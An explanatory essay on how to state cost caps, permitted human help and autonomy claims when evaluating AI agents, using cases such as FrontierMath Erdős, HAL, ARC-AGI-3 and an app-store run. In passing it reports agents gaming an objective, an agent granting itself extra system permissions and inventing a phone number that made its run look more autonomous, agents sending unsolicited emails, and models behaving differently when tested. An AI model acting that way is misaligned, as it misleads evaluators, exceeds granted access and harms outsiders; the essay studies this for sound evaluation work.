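These figures assume that somebody can reliably recognise a success. If nobody can, one of the five attempts has to be picked at random, which succeeds 25% of the time. Suppose instead that a checker accepts every real success but also 20% of failures, and the agent hands in the first accepted attempt. With five attempts, the agent has a 58% chance of handing in good work and a 35% chance of handing in bad work. Further attempts can raise the chance of good work to only 62.5%, because three in eight accepted attempts are bad.

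The figures also assume that attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. If an agent averages 25% because it always completes a quarter of the tasks and never completes the rest, repeating its attempts would add nothing. An evaluator can check for this by running the agent several times on each task.

### Two solved problems or five

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, shows how much the budget and the number of attempts can matter. Its 68 tasks come from questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The agent has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. This makes a success easy to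 recognise, provided the Lean version matches the original problem.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports official results for five models. Each model had one attempt per problem, which ended when the model found a proof, spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra's successful attempts cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. At that rate, Astra would spend $300 in about 20 hours, so it would reach the money limit well before the time limit.

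Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's setup. Including the official run, Astra solved five problems at least once, and the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) repeats that this is not a benchmark score, because the budgets, the setup and the number of attempts all varied. The figures answer different questions:

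| Figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 2 of 68 | How many problems did Astra solve in one attempt each, for at most $300? |
| 5 of 68 | How many did it solve at least once, with more money and more attempts? |
| About $10,000 | What does a solution cost on average at $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate? |
| Over $44,000 | How much did Epoch AI spend in total for each problem solved? |
| $47 to $1,384 | What did the successful attempts cost, leaving out the failures? |

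Adamczewski and Bloom's figure of $10,000 is rough because it is based on two successes. If the 68 problems were a random sample of similar ones, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, which would put the cost per solution between about $3,000 and $80,000. The figure of $44,000 is high partly because Epoch AI paid for solutions it already had, as Astra solved one problem six times and another four times.

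The extra attempts were far from independent. Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 completed attempts at the five problems it solved, but failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 others. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the successes would have been spread over many more problems. Retrying did help with some problems, since Astra solved two of the five in only one of three attempts. For most of the list, it found no solution in two to five attempts, and the results don't show how many more it would need.

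The $300 also had to pay for both finding an argument and writing it in Lean, and writing it in Lean can be much more work. Epoch AI gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model had solved with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. A low score under this cap is therefore weak evidence that a model couldn't find the mathematical idea.

In the official run, Epoch AI's software enforced the cap using the wrong prices. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, so attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. In one of these attempts, Astra solved a third problem for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and didn't count that solution because it was over the limit.

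This was the consistent choice, but it couldn't fully repair the run. The agent could check its remaining budget, and when it had actually spent $300, the display showed about $160. It might have worked differently if it had known its money was running out. The mistake also affects the official run's reported cost of roughly $20,000, which matches what the attempts would have cost if they had stopped at the intended cap. At Astra's actual prices, the failed attempts alone would come to more than $35,000.

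Other people and AI systems have since solved more of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI lists outside solutions but doesn't add them to any model's score. These solutions can help show whether AI can solve such problems at all, but not what it can do for $300, unless the solvers disclose their costs, including those of failed attempts.

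### Reporting cost beside accuracy

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues argued that evaluators should report cost even if they care only about which agent design is best. They tested three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with much simpler methods. One of these methods ran a model up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, and stopped once a program passed the example tests. It was about as accurate as the best published agent. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than this method, and the third cost over 50 times as much.

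The designers of the published agents had credited the agents' accuracy to features such as planning and reflection. Kapoor and colleagues' comparison suggests that retrying may explain much of that accuracy, at least on these easy problems. They left open whether the more elaborate designs help on harder ones.

Researchers have recommended plotting each agent's accuracy against its cost. The agents worth considering are those on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other agent is both cheaper and more accurate. A buyer can then decide whether a few extra percentage points of accuracy are worth the price.

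*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) did this on a larger scale, publishing costs alongside accuracy for 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost, so each success cost about 4.5 times as much with GPT-5. A setting that made models reason for longer lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons.

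HAL's cost figures contained an error. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-examined 134 runs from the published logs. In 70 of them, the software had counted every model call twice because two layers of the program each recorded it. The count was correct in another 46. The leaderboard listed one Claude Opus 4.1 run at $149.98, but it had cost $74.99.

The error doubled the recorded costs of some agents but not others, depending on the scaffold and the model's provider, so it could make one agent look twice as expensive as another that cost the same. The comparison between GPT-5 and o4-mini is probably more reliable than most, because both are OpenAI models and ran on that benchmark in the same scaffold.

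HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and added warnings dated 5 October 2026. By 3 November they had not recalculated the costs, and the project's repository had been archived since July. HAL is still a useful model of what to report, but anyone who needs a particular cost should recalculate it from the logs. Evaluators can catch such errors by comparing the software's total with the provider's bill.

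### Time limits and unused budgets

A time limit can decide whether a person or an agent comes out ahead. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning engineering problems, compares agents with human experts under time limits. In an invented example, an agent reaches 60 points within an hour and then stops improving. A human expert spends two hours reading the code and then gains 10 points an hour. After two hours the agent leads by 60 points to none. The expert draws level after eight hours and leads by 80 to 60 after ten. A report that gave only the two-hour or the ten-hour result would not show that the agent made faster early progress while the expert kept improving.

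Results also depend on how the contestants divide their time. An agent with eight hours could make one long attempt, or make eight one-hour attempts and submit the best. Several short attempts suit an agent that works fast and then gets stuck, if it can tell which attempt was best. An evaluator who compares agents with people should therefore report results at several time limits and say whether each contestant could restart.

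An agent may not use all of a generous limit. In the shadow evaluations, where agents worked on the questions of unpublished research papers, each agent had $3,000 to spend on its model. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agent studying personality traits spent just over a third of this, and the agent building a detector for distribution shift (a change in the kind of data a model receives) spent about 40%. Both could check their spending and remaining time at any moment. The agent studying personality traits planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after 5. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer rejected the paper again.

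The researchers then gave the agents another 24 hours, on top of the original 120, to make the improvements they had listed. The papers were still poor. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that more time or money would probably not have changed the main results. Their evidence supports this for agents that manage their own work in this way, but a scaffold that forced the agents to explore for longer might have done better.

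Their repeat of the detector task used roughly this kind of scaffold, which restarted GPT-5.6 Sol with a new review of its paper whenever it stopped early. The model spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on testing hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

An evaluator who reports that an agent failed "with a $3,000 budget" should therefore also report how much it spent and why it stopped. If the agent gave up early, the result shows how it manages a large budget on its own, not the most that $3,000 of computation could achieve. Some evaluators respond by telling the agent to keep going. Kirgis and colleagues point to PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can train small language models. According to its leaderboard, people prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out.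 Such prompting brings the agent closer to full effort, but the result no longer shows what it would have done alone.

### What a cap has to state

"The agent may spend at most $1,000" leaves several points open, and each can change the verdict.

- Prices. The cap should name the provider, the date and any discounts. HAL used prices from 24 September 2025. Providers often charge less for text that the model has recently read, and on *TraceBench*'s list this "cached" input costs a tenth of the normal price for Opus 4.6. Reading 20 million tokens would therefore cost $100 if they were all new and $10 if they were all cached.
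- The version of the model. HAL's developers found that some providers change a model without notice, and that a service which passes requests on to several providers may supply a compressed version under the same name. A cheap run may therefore have used a different model from the one in the report.
- Models without a price. Someone who runs a freely available model on their own machines has to estimate its cost, as the researchers behind *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* did. The cap should say how.
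- Failed runs. A $1,000 cap may apply to each attempt or to the whole project. If it applies to each attempt, a developer could spend $50,000 on 50 attempts and report only the one that worked. The cap should also cover trial runs and say whether a run that a server fault interrupts counts as an attempt.
- Setup. Preparing accounts, instructions and software may cost more than the run, but one preparation may serve many runs.
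- Other services. In the shadow evaluations, rented graphics processors came out of a separate allowance, so the $3,000 was not the full cost.
- Human labour. Time spent on helping the agent or checking its work needs an hourly rate, or a separate limit in hours.
- What happens at the limit. The agent may have to stop at once, or it may get to hand in unfinished work.

Setup costs are hard to assign because the amount per task depends on how often someone will use the agent. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) separate fixed costs, which a developer pays once, from variable costs, which arise with every task. In one experiment, they paid in advance for a search for shorter prompts. This cut a question-answering agent's variable cost by 53% with similar accuracy, but it saved money overall only after about 1,350 tasks. It is reasonable to count the whole setup cost in a claim about a single project,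 but fairer to count a small share per project if the claim is about a service that handles thousands of them.

Liu found that the grader for HAL's airline benchmark checked a conversation only if it ended in one of the expected ways. About half of the runs by HAL's general-purpose agent ended differently, and the software recorded them as failures without checking the work. When Liu graded them, a 13-point gap between this agent and a specialised one disappeared. These runs hadn't reached a limit, but a run that stops at a cap could also be recorded as a failure without being graded. Evaluators should decide beforehand whether to grade whatever the agent has finished by then, and check that the grader follows that decision.

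### How price changes loosen a cap

A fixed dollar cap becomes easier to meet if prices fall. If the price of computation halved every year, $300 would buy in three years what costs $2,400 today. A forecaster who predicts whether an agent will do a task for $300 by 2029 is therefore predicting prices as well as the agent's ability.

Prices for leading models have fallen in some cases. HAL's price list from September 2025 gives $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, while *TraceBench* uses $25 for its successor, Opus 4.6. A $300 budget buys 4 million output tokens at the first price and 12 million at the second. But a new model can also cost more. Epoch AI found that Astra was about twice as expensive as GPT-5.6 Sol. A new model may also need fewer tokens to do the same work. A forecaster therefore can't infer the trend in a task's cost directly from a general trend in token prices.

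A dollar limit buys more computation as prices fall, and whether this is a fault depends on the claim. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish researchers, who want measurements that stay the same over time, from people choosing a product, who want to know today's price. They suggest that researchers avoid dollar costs and compare models by, for example, the computation used to train them. For people choosing a product, the result should reflect falling prices, since a question like "Can a small business get this done for $300?" should become easier to answer yes when computation gets cheaper.

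Human labour slows the effect. In the earlier example, an attempt cost $20, checking it cost $30 and a success cost $200. If the price of an attempt fell to $2, a success would still cost $128, because checking would still cost $30. A $100 cap on computation alone would then buy 50 attempts instead of five and make a success almost certain. If the cap also covered checking, it would buy three attempts instead of two, and the chance of success would rise only from 44% to 58%. Forecasters who leave checking out of a cap may therefore expect agents to become economical much sooner than they will.

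Another option is to set the cap as a share of the cost of human work, such as half of what a professional would charge. The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200, so its cap would be $100. This tests whether the agent can do the work for less than a person would charge, which is close to what a client wants to know. The cap also adjusts to the size of the task, whereas a flat $100 would be generous for a simple logo and very tight for an animated film.

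A cap based on what a person would charge needs an agreed price. Freelancers in different countries charge different amounts for the same work, and their quotes cover more than the hours worked. If clients start paying people less because agents can do the work, the cap also falls, just as agents become more useful. Fixing the price on the day the question opens avoids this, but like any fixed sum, the cap then loosens as computation gets cheaper.

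For some tasks, there is no known cost of human work on which to base a spending limit. Nobody had solved the problems in FrontierMath Erdős when the benchmark opened, so the hours a solution would take were unknown. Erdős offered prizes for some of them, but the amounts reflected how important or difficult he thought the problems were. For such tasks, a fixed budget, with prices as of a stated date, is easier to apply. Results at two or three budget levels would show how much the outcome depends on the amount available.

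## Deciding and recording what human help is allowed

A cost cap can include the price of an hour of human help, but whoever writes the specification still has to decide what people may do in that hour. Restarting a crashed program and telling the agent which approach to try might each take an engineer ten minutes, but only the second solves part of the problem for the agent.

### Where people contribute

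People can contribute to an agent's result at seven points. If a report leaves one of them out, readers may credit the agent with something a person did.

| Point | Example | What readers may wrongly credit to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and wording the task | A manager picks a problem with a clear answer and describes it well. | Finding a problem worth solving |
| Building the scaffold | An engineer writes software that saves the agent's notes. | Keeping track of long work |
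| Granting accounts and permissions | Somebody opens a developer account. | Getting access |
| Clearing obstacles | Somebody solves a CAPTCHA. | Coping with the live web |
| Giving advice | An expert suggests another method. | Recovering from a dead end |
| Selecting the best output | A designer picks one of ten logos. | Telling good work from bad |
| Finishing the work | An editor corrects the last errors. | Delivering something ready to use |

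Help given before the run is easy to overlook. In one of the ten open-world evaluations that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, a Cloudflare engineer used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, in about a week and for about $1,100. The new version covered 94% of the original's programming interface. But Next.js already had extensive tests for the agent to work against, and an existing tool, Vite, provided much of the functionality. The result is good evidence that an agent can rebuild software that people have already specified in detail, but much weaker evidence that an agent could have designed the framework.

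The survey describes the human role in each project in a word or two. Five were "setup-only", two involved monitoring, two were collaborative and one was mixed. These labels can leave out a lot of work, since choosing how to organise hundreds of agents is a substantial contribution even if nobody intervenes afterwards. Cursor's browser counts as setup-only, but its agents first had equal standing, and only two or three worked effectively until a hierarchy replaced that arrangement.

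The mixed project shows how much advice can matter. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and his collaborators asked two coding agents to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to work as a general-purpose computer. When the agents worked alone, both failed and resorted to solutions that gamed the objective. Claude Code succeeded only with human guidance, and the network it then trained could carry out multi-step computations that weren't in its training data.

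Advice can also change which agent looks best. Chen and Chen (2026), in *JarvisBench*, tested agents on long tasks in which a decision came up partway through that depended on what the user wanted. In one condition the agent worked alone. In the other, a second model watched the work and could pause it to put a question to the user, whose part a language model played. The agent's own model, scaffold and tools stayed the same. These are the average scores out of 100 on the 20 tasks for a single agent, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the go-between:

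| Model doing the work | Alone | With answers from the user | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 83.1 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.1 | 77.7 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.2 | 62.1 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 67.1 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 51.6 | 76.3 | 0.85 |
| GLM 5.2 | 51.0 | 75.6 | 0.85 |

Less than one question per task was enough to move GPT-5.6 Sol from third place to last and DeepSeek V4-Pro from fifth to third, though the exact order is uncertain with only 20 tasks. The gains are probably larger than they would be on ordinary work, because Chen and Chen chose tasks that an agent couldn't do well without the user's input. The choice of go-between also affected scores. Opus 4.8 scored 83.1 with help when GPT-5.6 Sol was the go-between, but 70.4 when Opus 4.8 filled that role too.

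The user in these tests supplied preferences and decisions, and the agent still had to do the work. An evaluator could reasonably allow this help when testing whether an agent can carry out a client's wishes. But the scores don't show whether the agents could identify when to ask, because another model determined that for them.

### Why some tests permit help and others must forbid it

A driving instructor who wants to know whether a learner can park may take over at a difficult junction on the way to the car park. If the instructor let the learner stall there, the lesson would end before the learner tried to park. An examiner who took over at the junction would have to fail the learner, because a licence allows the holder to drive alone.

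Kapoor and colleagues argue for permitting help for a reason similar to the instructor's. They want to find the highest level of ability an agent can reach, because what is possible today only under favourable conditions may soon be common. A test of autonomy resembles the examiner's test, because it tests the claim that the agent needs no human present.

Even when a test is meant to find the most an agent can do, human help must be limited to things outside the ability being tested. If somebody had told the agent what to enter in each of Apple's forms, the app-store run would have measured that person's knowledge of the process.

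Some claims fall between the two. Kapoor and colleagues warn that spammers may soon use agents to submit thousands of apps. They point out that the setup work would hardly deter a spammer, who would do it only once. Their eight hours of setup, spread over 1,000 apps, comes to about half a minute per app. Interventions during the run may have to be repeated for each app. If every app needed five five-minute interventions, 1,000 apps would take more than 400 hours of human work. The real figure would probably be much lower, because one login might serve many apps and a crash wouldn't happen every time. The strength of the warning therefore depends on which interventions would recur, which a count of them doesn't show.

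### The app-store run in full

The app-store run was the first experiment of CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that regularly conducts open-world evaluations. The agent had to write and submit the app, obtain the certificates that identify the app's maker, and prepare screenshots and a description for the store.

The main success criterion was whether the app eventually appeared in the store. Kapoor and colleagues also counted human interventions and noted which were avoidable. The agent could message the team for help, and the researchers checked on it once a day in case it had got stuck without asking.

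The agent had administrator rights on its virtual Mac and could see the screen and control the mouse and keyboard. Its actions, written reasoning and screenshots were recorded. The setup took eight hours of work and cost about $50 in model use.

During the two dry runs, when a command stalled because macOS was asking for permission, the agent took a screenshot, found the "Allow" button and clicked it. It used the screen control people had given it to grant itself further permissions. An evaluator who lists only the permissions people gave at the start would miss the ones the agent granted itself.

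The researchers told the agent that it was being evaluated. Hiding this might not have worked, because recent models often recognise tests, and they may behave differently in them. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that awareness matters less in a test of ability, since an agent that completes the task has shown that it can. This argument is convincing for whether the app reached the store, but less convincing for the number of requests for help, because the agent knew that the researchers would count the avoidable ones.

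During the main run, people intervened for these reasons:

| Cause | Kapoor and colleagues' classification |
|---|---|
| Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs, such as the approval of a two-factor login. | Unavoidable |
| The agent needed a person to log in to the Apple developer account. | Unavoidable |
| OpenClaw's background program crashed, and somebody had to restart it. | Infrastructure fault |
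| The researchers required the agent to get their approval before release, to comply with Apple's policy. | Unavoidable |
| The agent couldn't find credentials that it had already received. | Limitation of the agent |

The paper gives only three causes for the first four interventions. The fourth appears to be the login request, which is described in a footnote to Kapoor and colleagues' essay version. They documented their interventions much more carefully than most evaluators do, so this small gap suggests that details are quickly lost without a fixed format.

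Missing credentials interrupted the agent's checks on the app, so it asked for help. A team member suggested that it reuse the credentials it already had and deal with the two-factor login. The agent briefly searched its memory but didn't try to sign in. Instead, it found an Apple API key still stored in the expected hidden folder and used it to resume its checks. The team member had neither supplied nor mentioned the key, so the help amounted to a reminder to keep looking.

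Kapoor and colleagues describe the incident as a failure of memory management, not a gap in capability, because the agent could log in once it had the right information. This is reasonable if the claim is about whether the agent can handle Apple's forms. But a business that leaves an agent alone for ten days needs it to remember where things are, so if the claim is that the agent can work unattended for that long, the incident does show a gap in capability.

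The crash could also count as a failure of the agent, because OpenClaw was the scaffold and therefore part of the agent. Kapoor and colleagues state that none of the first four interventions reflects a shortcoming of the agent, but they acknowledge that classifying the crash as infrastructure was a judgment call. The crash is incidental to a claim about Opus 4.6, but if the claim is about the system somebody would install, the system failed and a person had to restart it, so the run had two failures that required help.

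### The phone number that nobody asked for

The phone number the agent invented for Apple's review form came from a range reserved for fictional use. Nobody noticed until the researchers reviewed the logs.

If the agent had asked for a real number, the researchers would have recorded a sixth intervention. It invented a number instead, so the count stayed at five, and the run looked more autonomous because of something the agent should not have done. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions may have contributed, since they had told the agent that avoidable requests would count against it. One run can't confirm this. But scoring agents by how rarely they ask for help gives them an incentive to guess, so evaluators who do this should check for guesses as carefully as they check for requests.

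The finished app's sound switch did nothing, and one of the screenshots in its store listing had visible formatting errors.

The run cost about $991. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through the wait, without being told to save money, the agent handed the checks to subagents that didn't need its whole history and began keeping shorter daily notes. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400.

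The logs show that the agent made this saving itself, but the high starting cost came partly from the researchers' decision to wake it every five minutes. Neither would have been clear from a report that gave only the total.

### A record of interventions

Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how people step in. Their own run suggests a form with five entries for each intervention: the time, the cause, what the person did, who decided, and whether it was avoidable. For the missing credentials, it could look like this:

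| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Give the date, the hour and the stage of the task. | While the app was waiting for Apple's decision (the exact time would come from the log) |
| Cause | Describe what stopped the agent. | It couldn't find credentials it had received earlier. |
| Action | Quote or describe exactly what the person said or did. | A team member suggested reusing the credentials and completing the two-factor login. |
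| Who decided | Say who asked for help and who chose the response. | The agent asked, and the team member chose what to suggest. |
| Avoidable? | Give the judgment and the reason for it. | Yes, because the agent already had what it needed. |

The exact wording of the action matters because a hint can contain anything from encouragement to the full answer. Recording who decided that help was needed shows whether the agent noticed it was stuck or a person had to step in. Giving the reason for calling an intervention avoidable lets readers disagree with the judgment, as they might about the crash. For claims about large-scale use, evaluators should also record whether the agent would need the same help next time.

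A complete record also includes moments when nobody intervened but somebody should have, such as the invented phone number. It also includes changes that people made to the scaffold after each dry run, because these contribute to the final result even though they don't count as interventions during the run.

Finding such moments means reading the logs, which is slow because they can run to hundreds of millions of tokens for long tasks. Evaluators can have a language model search them, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that no search is certain to find everything of interest. They published their logs so that others could check their conclusions and look for behaviour they had missed.

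Reading the logs afterwards is also too late to prevent harm. In AI Village, a project that gives several agents their own computers and shared goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second agent watch the first and report anything unusual as it happens. The specification should state what this monitor may do, because a monitor that corrects the agent directly becomes part of the system being tested. If it only alerts the researchers, any help still comes from people.

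### When the scaffold makes the difference

The choices scaffold builders make before a run can affect the score more than any help during it. For example, evaluators ran the same model with two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games.

In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, takes an action and sees what changes. Nobody tells it the rules or even the goal, so it gets no help from the wording of the task. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who are also new to the game. Reasoning and tool calls that don't affect the game don't count as actions.

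The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, published results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward whatever notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction, which summarises a conversation when it becomes too long.

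| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap is 36 points for maximum effort and 45 points for high effort. Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting, though all these runs cost more than the $10,000 limit for a single run in ARC Prize's testing policy.

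OpenAI had argued for such features in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. In OpenAI's own comparison, retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should use the settings its customers get in ChatGPT and Codex, because a benchmark always measures those settings along with the model.

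ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and it believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both results with clear labels, and it does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

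François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, had made a related distinction in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, provided the evaluator reports them and the cost. He conceded that comparisons between companies might then be less equal.

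An earlier experiment supports this distinction. The Decoder reports that with a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the first score evidently came from the builders' knowledge of the game. Astra's scores come from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, so the Provider Adapter's builders are unlikely to have put solutions in it. ARC Prize acknowledges that some of these games could leak, since it has to send them to the companies' servers.

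There is also a good argument that the Standard harness handicaps the model, because the model could keep only what it had written in its notes, while the people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. On the other hand, deciding what to write down is part of managing a long task, so the Standard harness tests a relevant skill. The Provider Adapter's result is more useful for choosing a product, but the Standard result is safer for comparing models until every company's model has been tested with both.

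A comparison has to use the same harness on both sides. OpenAI's launch table listed Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, with a footnote disclosing that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, had repeated the comparison without mentioning the difference. On the Standard harness, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

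A model sometimes writes part of its own scaffold, the software around it. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, since the human players had no such tools. But no person wrote these programs, so a record of human help should list who wrote each part of the scaffold.

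### How companies describe autonomy

AI companies also make claims about how much of their research is now done by agents. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

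Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. This figure leaves out failed tasks. If 60 of 100 tasks succeeded, for example, the agents would have completed fewer than 30 of the 100 alone. The figure also combines all kinds of intervention, so restarting a program would count the same as redesigning an experiment, though only redesigning the experiment does part of the research.

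In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used a stronger word, reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed.

The figures don't establish that Anthropic's claim describes more autonomy than OpenAI's, even though a leader normally decides what to do and an intern normally works for somebody else. OpenAI's figure measures how often people stepped in during successful tasks of a certain length, while Anthropic's measures the share of all its research work in which Claude had a certain role. The 26% would stay the same even if people intervened in every project that Claude leads. It also depends on how Anthropic divides up its research, since one large project could count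 as one item or as fifty.

Both companies reported these figures about their own systems, and both benefit if customers and investors believe them. The figures may be accurate, but outsiders can't check them the way they can check the app-store run, whose logs are public. The closest independent evidence comes from the shadow evaluations of unpublished research questions, in which agents did all the engineering but produced papers that the original researchers rejected. Those evaluations covered two questions and mostly used an older model, so they don't contradict either company's figures. But they are a reason to ask whether a figure for "research" covers engineering, choosing what to study, or both.

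A dispute in the same month concerned help that an agent may have received before it started work. Reuters reported on 23 September that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then asked, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), how much of the finding was Claude's. A research group in Copenhagen told the newspaper that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

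The two accounts are compatible if the claim is that Claude "helped", but not if it is that Claude made the discovery alone. The group says its members contributed at two of the seven points, by choosing what to study and by giving Claude information about it. How much this reduces Claude's share depends on what they told it. After four years of work, the group might have left Claude one difficult step, or it might already have reached the main conclusion. The group's account is also self-reported, and scientists have as much reason to want credit for a discovery as a company does.

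Researchers could make such disputes easier to settle by writing down what they already know, and which questions are still open, before they give an agent their data. If they dated the file and kept the full conversation, an independent biologist could compare the agent's result with what the group knew at the start.

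## Writing a forecasting question about an agent's task

A forecaster doesn't control the agent's run, so the question has to state which evidence will settle it. *Hurtling through 2026*, a review of predictions about AI, includes a task without such a statement, which was to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, food and cake. One language model judged that an agent had probably done this without anybody documenting it, and another disagreed. The reviewer leaned towards the sceptical model, but thought agents might manage if someone put more work into the scaffold and spent more than a child's party is worth. The verdict was "unclear". If the question had capped spending and required documentation of a real party, the answer on this evidence would have been a clear no.

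### From a rough idea to a question

Metaculus's *Question writing and submission guidelines* give a procedure that would also work on other platforms. Here are its main steps, applied to the rough question "Will an AI agent publish an app on its own by 2028?"

1. Define the terms. "Publish" could mean that Apple approves the app or that users can download it. "On its own" may or may not allow a person to restart a crashed program. "By 2028" could mean the start of that year or the end.
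2. Name the sources. The app's store page can show that the app exists, but only a report from the people who ran the agent can show how much they helped.
3. Cover edge cases. Apple may reject the first version, and the agent may correct it and try again.
4. Add fallbacks. Say what happens if nobody publishes the cost, or if Apple changes how its store works.
5. Choose a resolver, and make sure the decision won't take too long.
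6. Apply the clairvoyance test.

A question passes the clairvoyance test, which comes from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, if someone who can see the future could say definitely whether the event happened. The rough question fails because a clairvoyant could watch every keystroke of a run and still not know whether a restart means the agent wasn't working on its own. If a subject is too vague to pass, Metaculus suggests asking several narrower questions. "Will the US decline as a world power?" could become separate questions about its GDP ranking, the dollar's role as a reserve currency and the national debt.

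A question can pass this test and still be impossible to resolve, because the resolver can't see everything a clairvoyant can. Metaculus also rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it considers them important enough. Nobody can read the logs of a ten-day run in that time, so criteria for agent tasks usually have to rely on a report that lists the help and the cost.

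Metaculus's *Question Approval Checklist* adds some rules that matter for agents. Dates should be absolute, because a reader ten years later may not know when "the next two years" began. The headline should claim no more and no less than the criteria. The outcome shouldn't depend on whether someone uses particular words, unless the words have a formal meaning. Metaculus's *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* seems to depart from this last rule. It resolved no, which is evidence of what the laboratories chose to announce but only indirect evidence of what their systems could do.

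A question also needs a realistic way to resolve to each possible answer. Metaculus warns against questions that have a clear way to resolve yes but none to resolve no, so that the only realistic outcomes are yes and annulment. "Will any agent have published an app unaided?" has this fault, because one documented case would be enough for a yes, but no search could show that no agent had ever done it. The usual remedy is to say that the question resolves no unless suitable evidence appears by a stated date.

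A question is difficult to fix once people have made forecasts. Metaculus may clarify an open question if it hasn't been open long, if its criteria conflict, or if the new detail doesn't change the meaning much. For example, if a question asks whether an agent will complete a task "on its own", a late announcement that this permits restarts would make yes more likely and penalise forecasters who had relied on the stricter reading.

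### Ambiguous and misaligned criteria

Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, distinguishes two faults that need different fixes. Ambiguous criteria leave it unclear which outcomes count, while misaligned criteria may be clear but don't capture what the person asking wanted to know.

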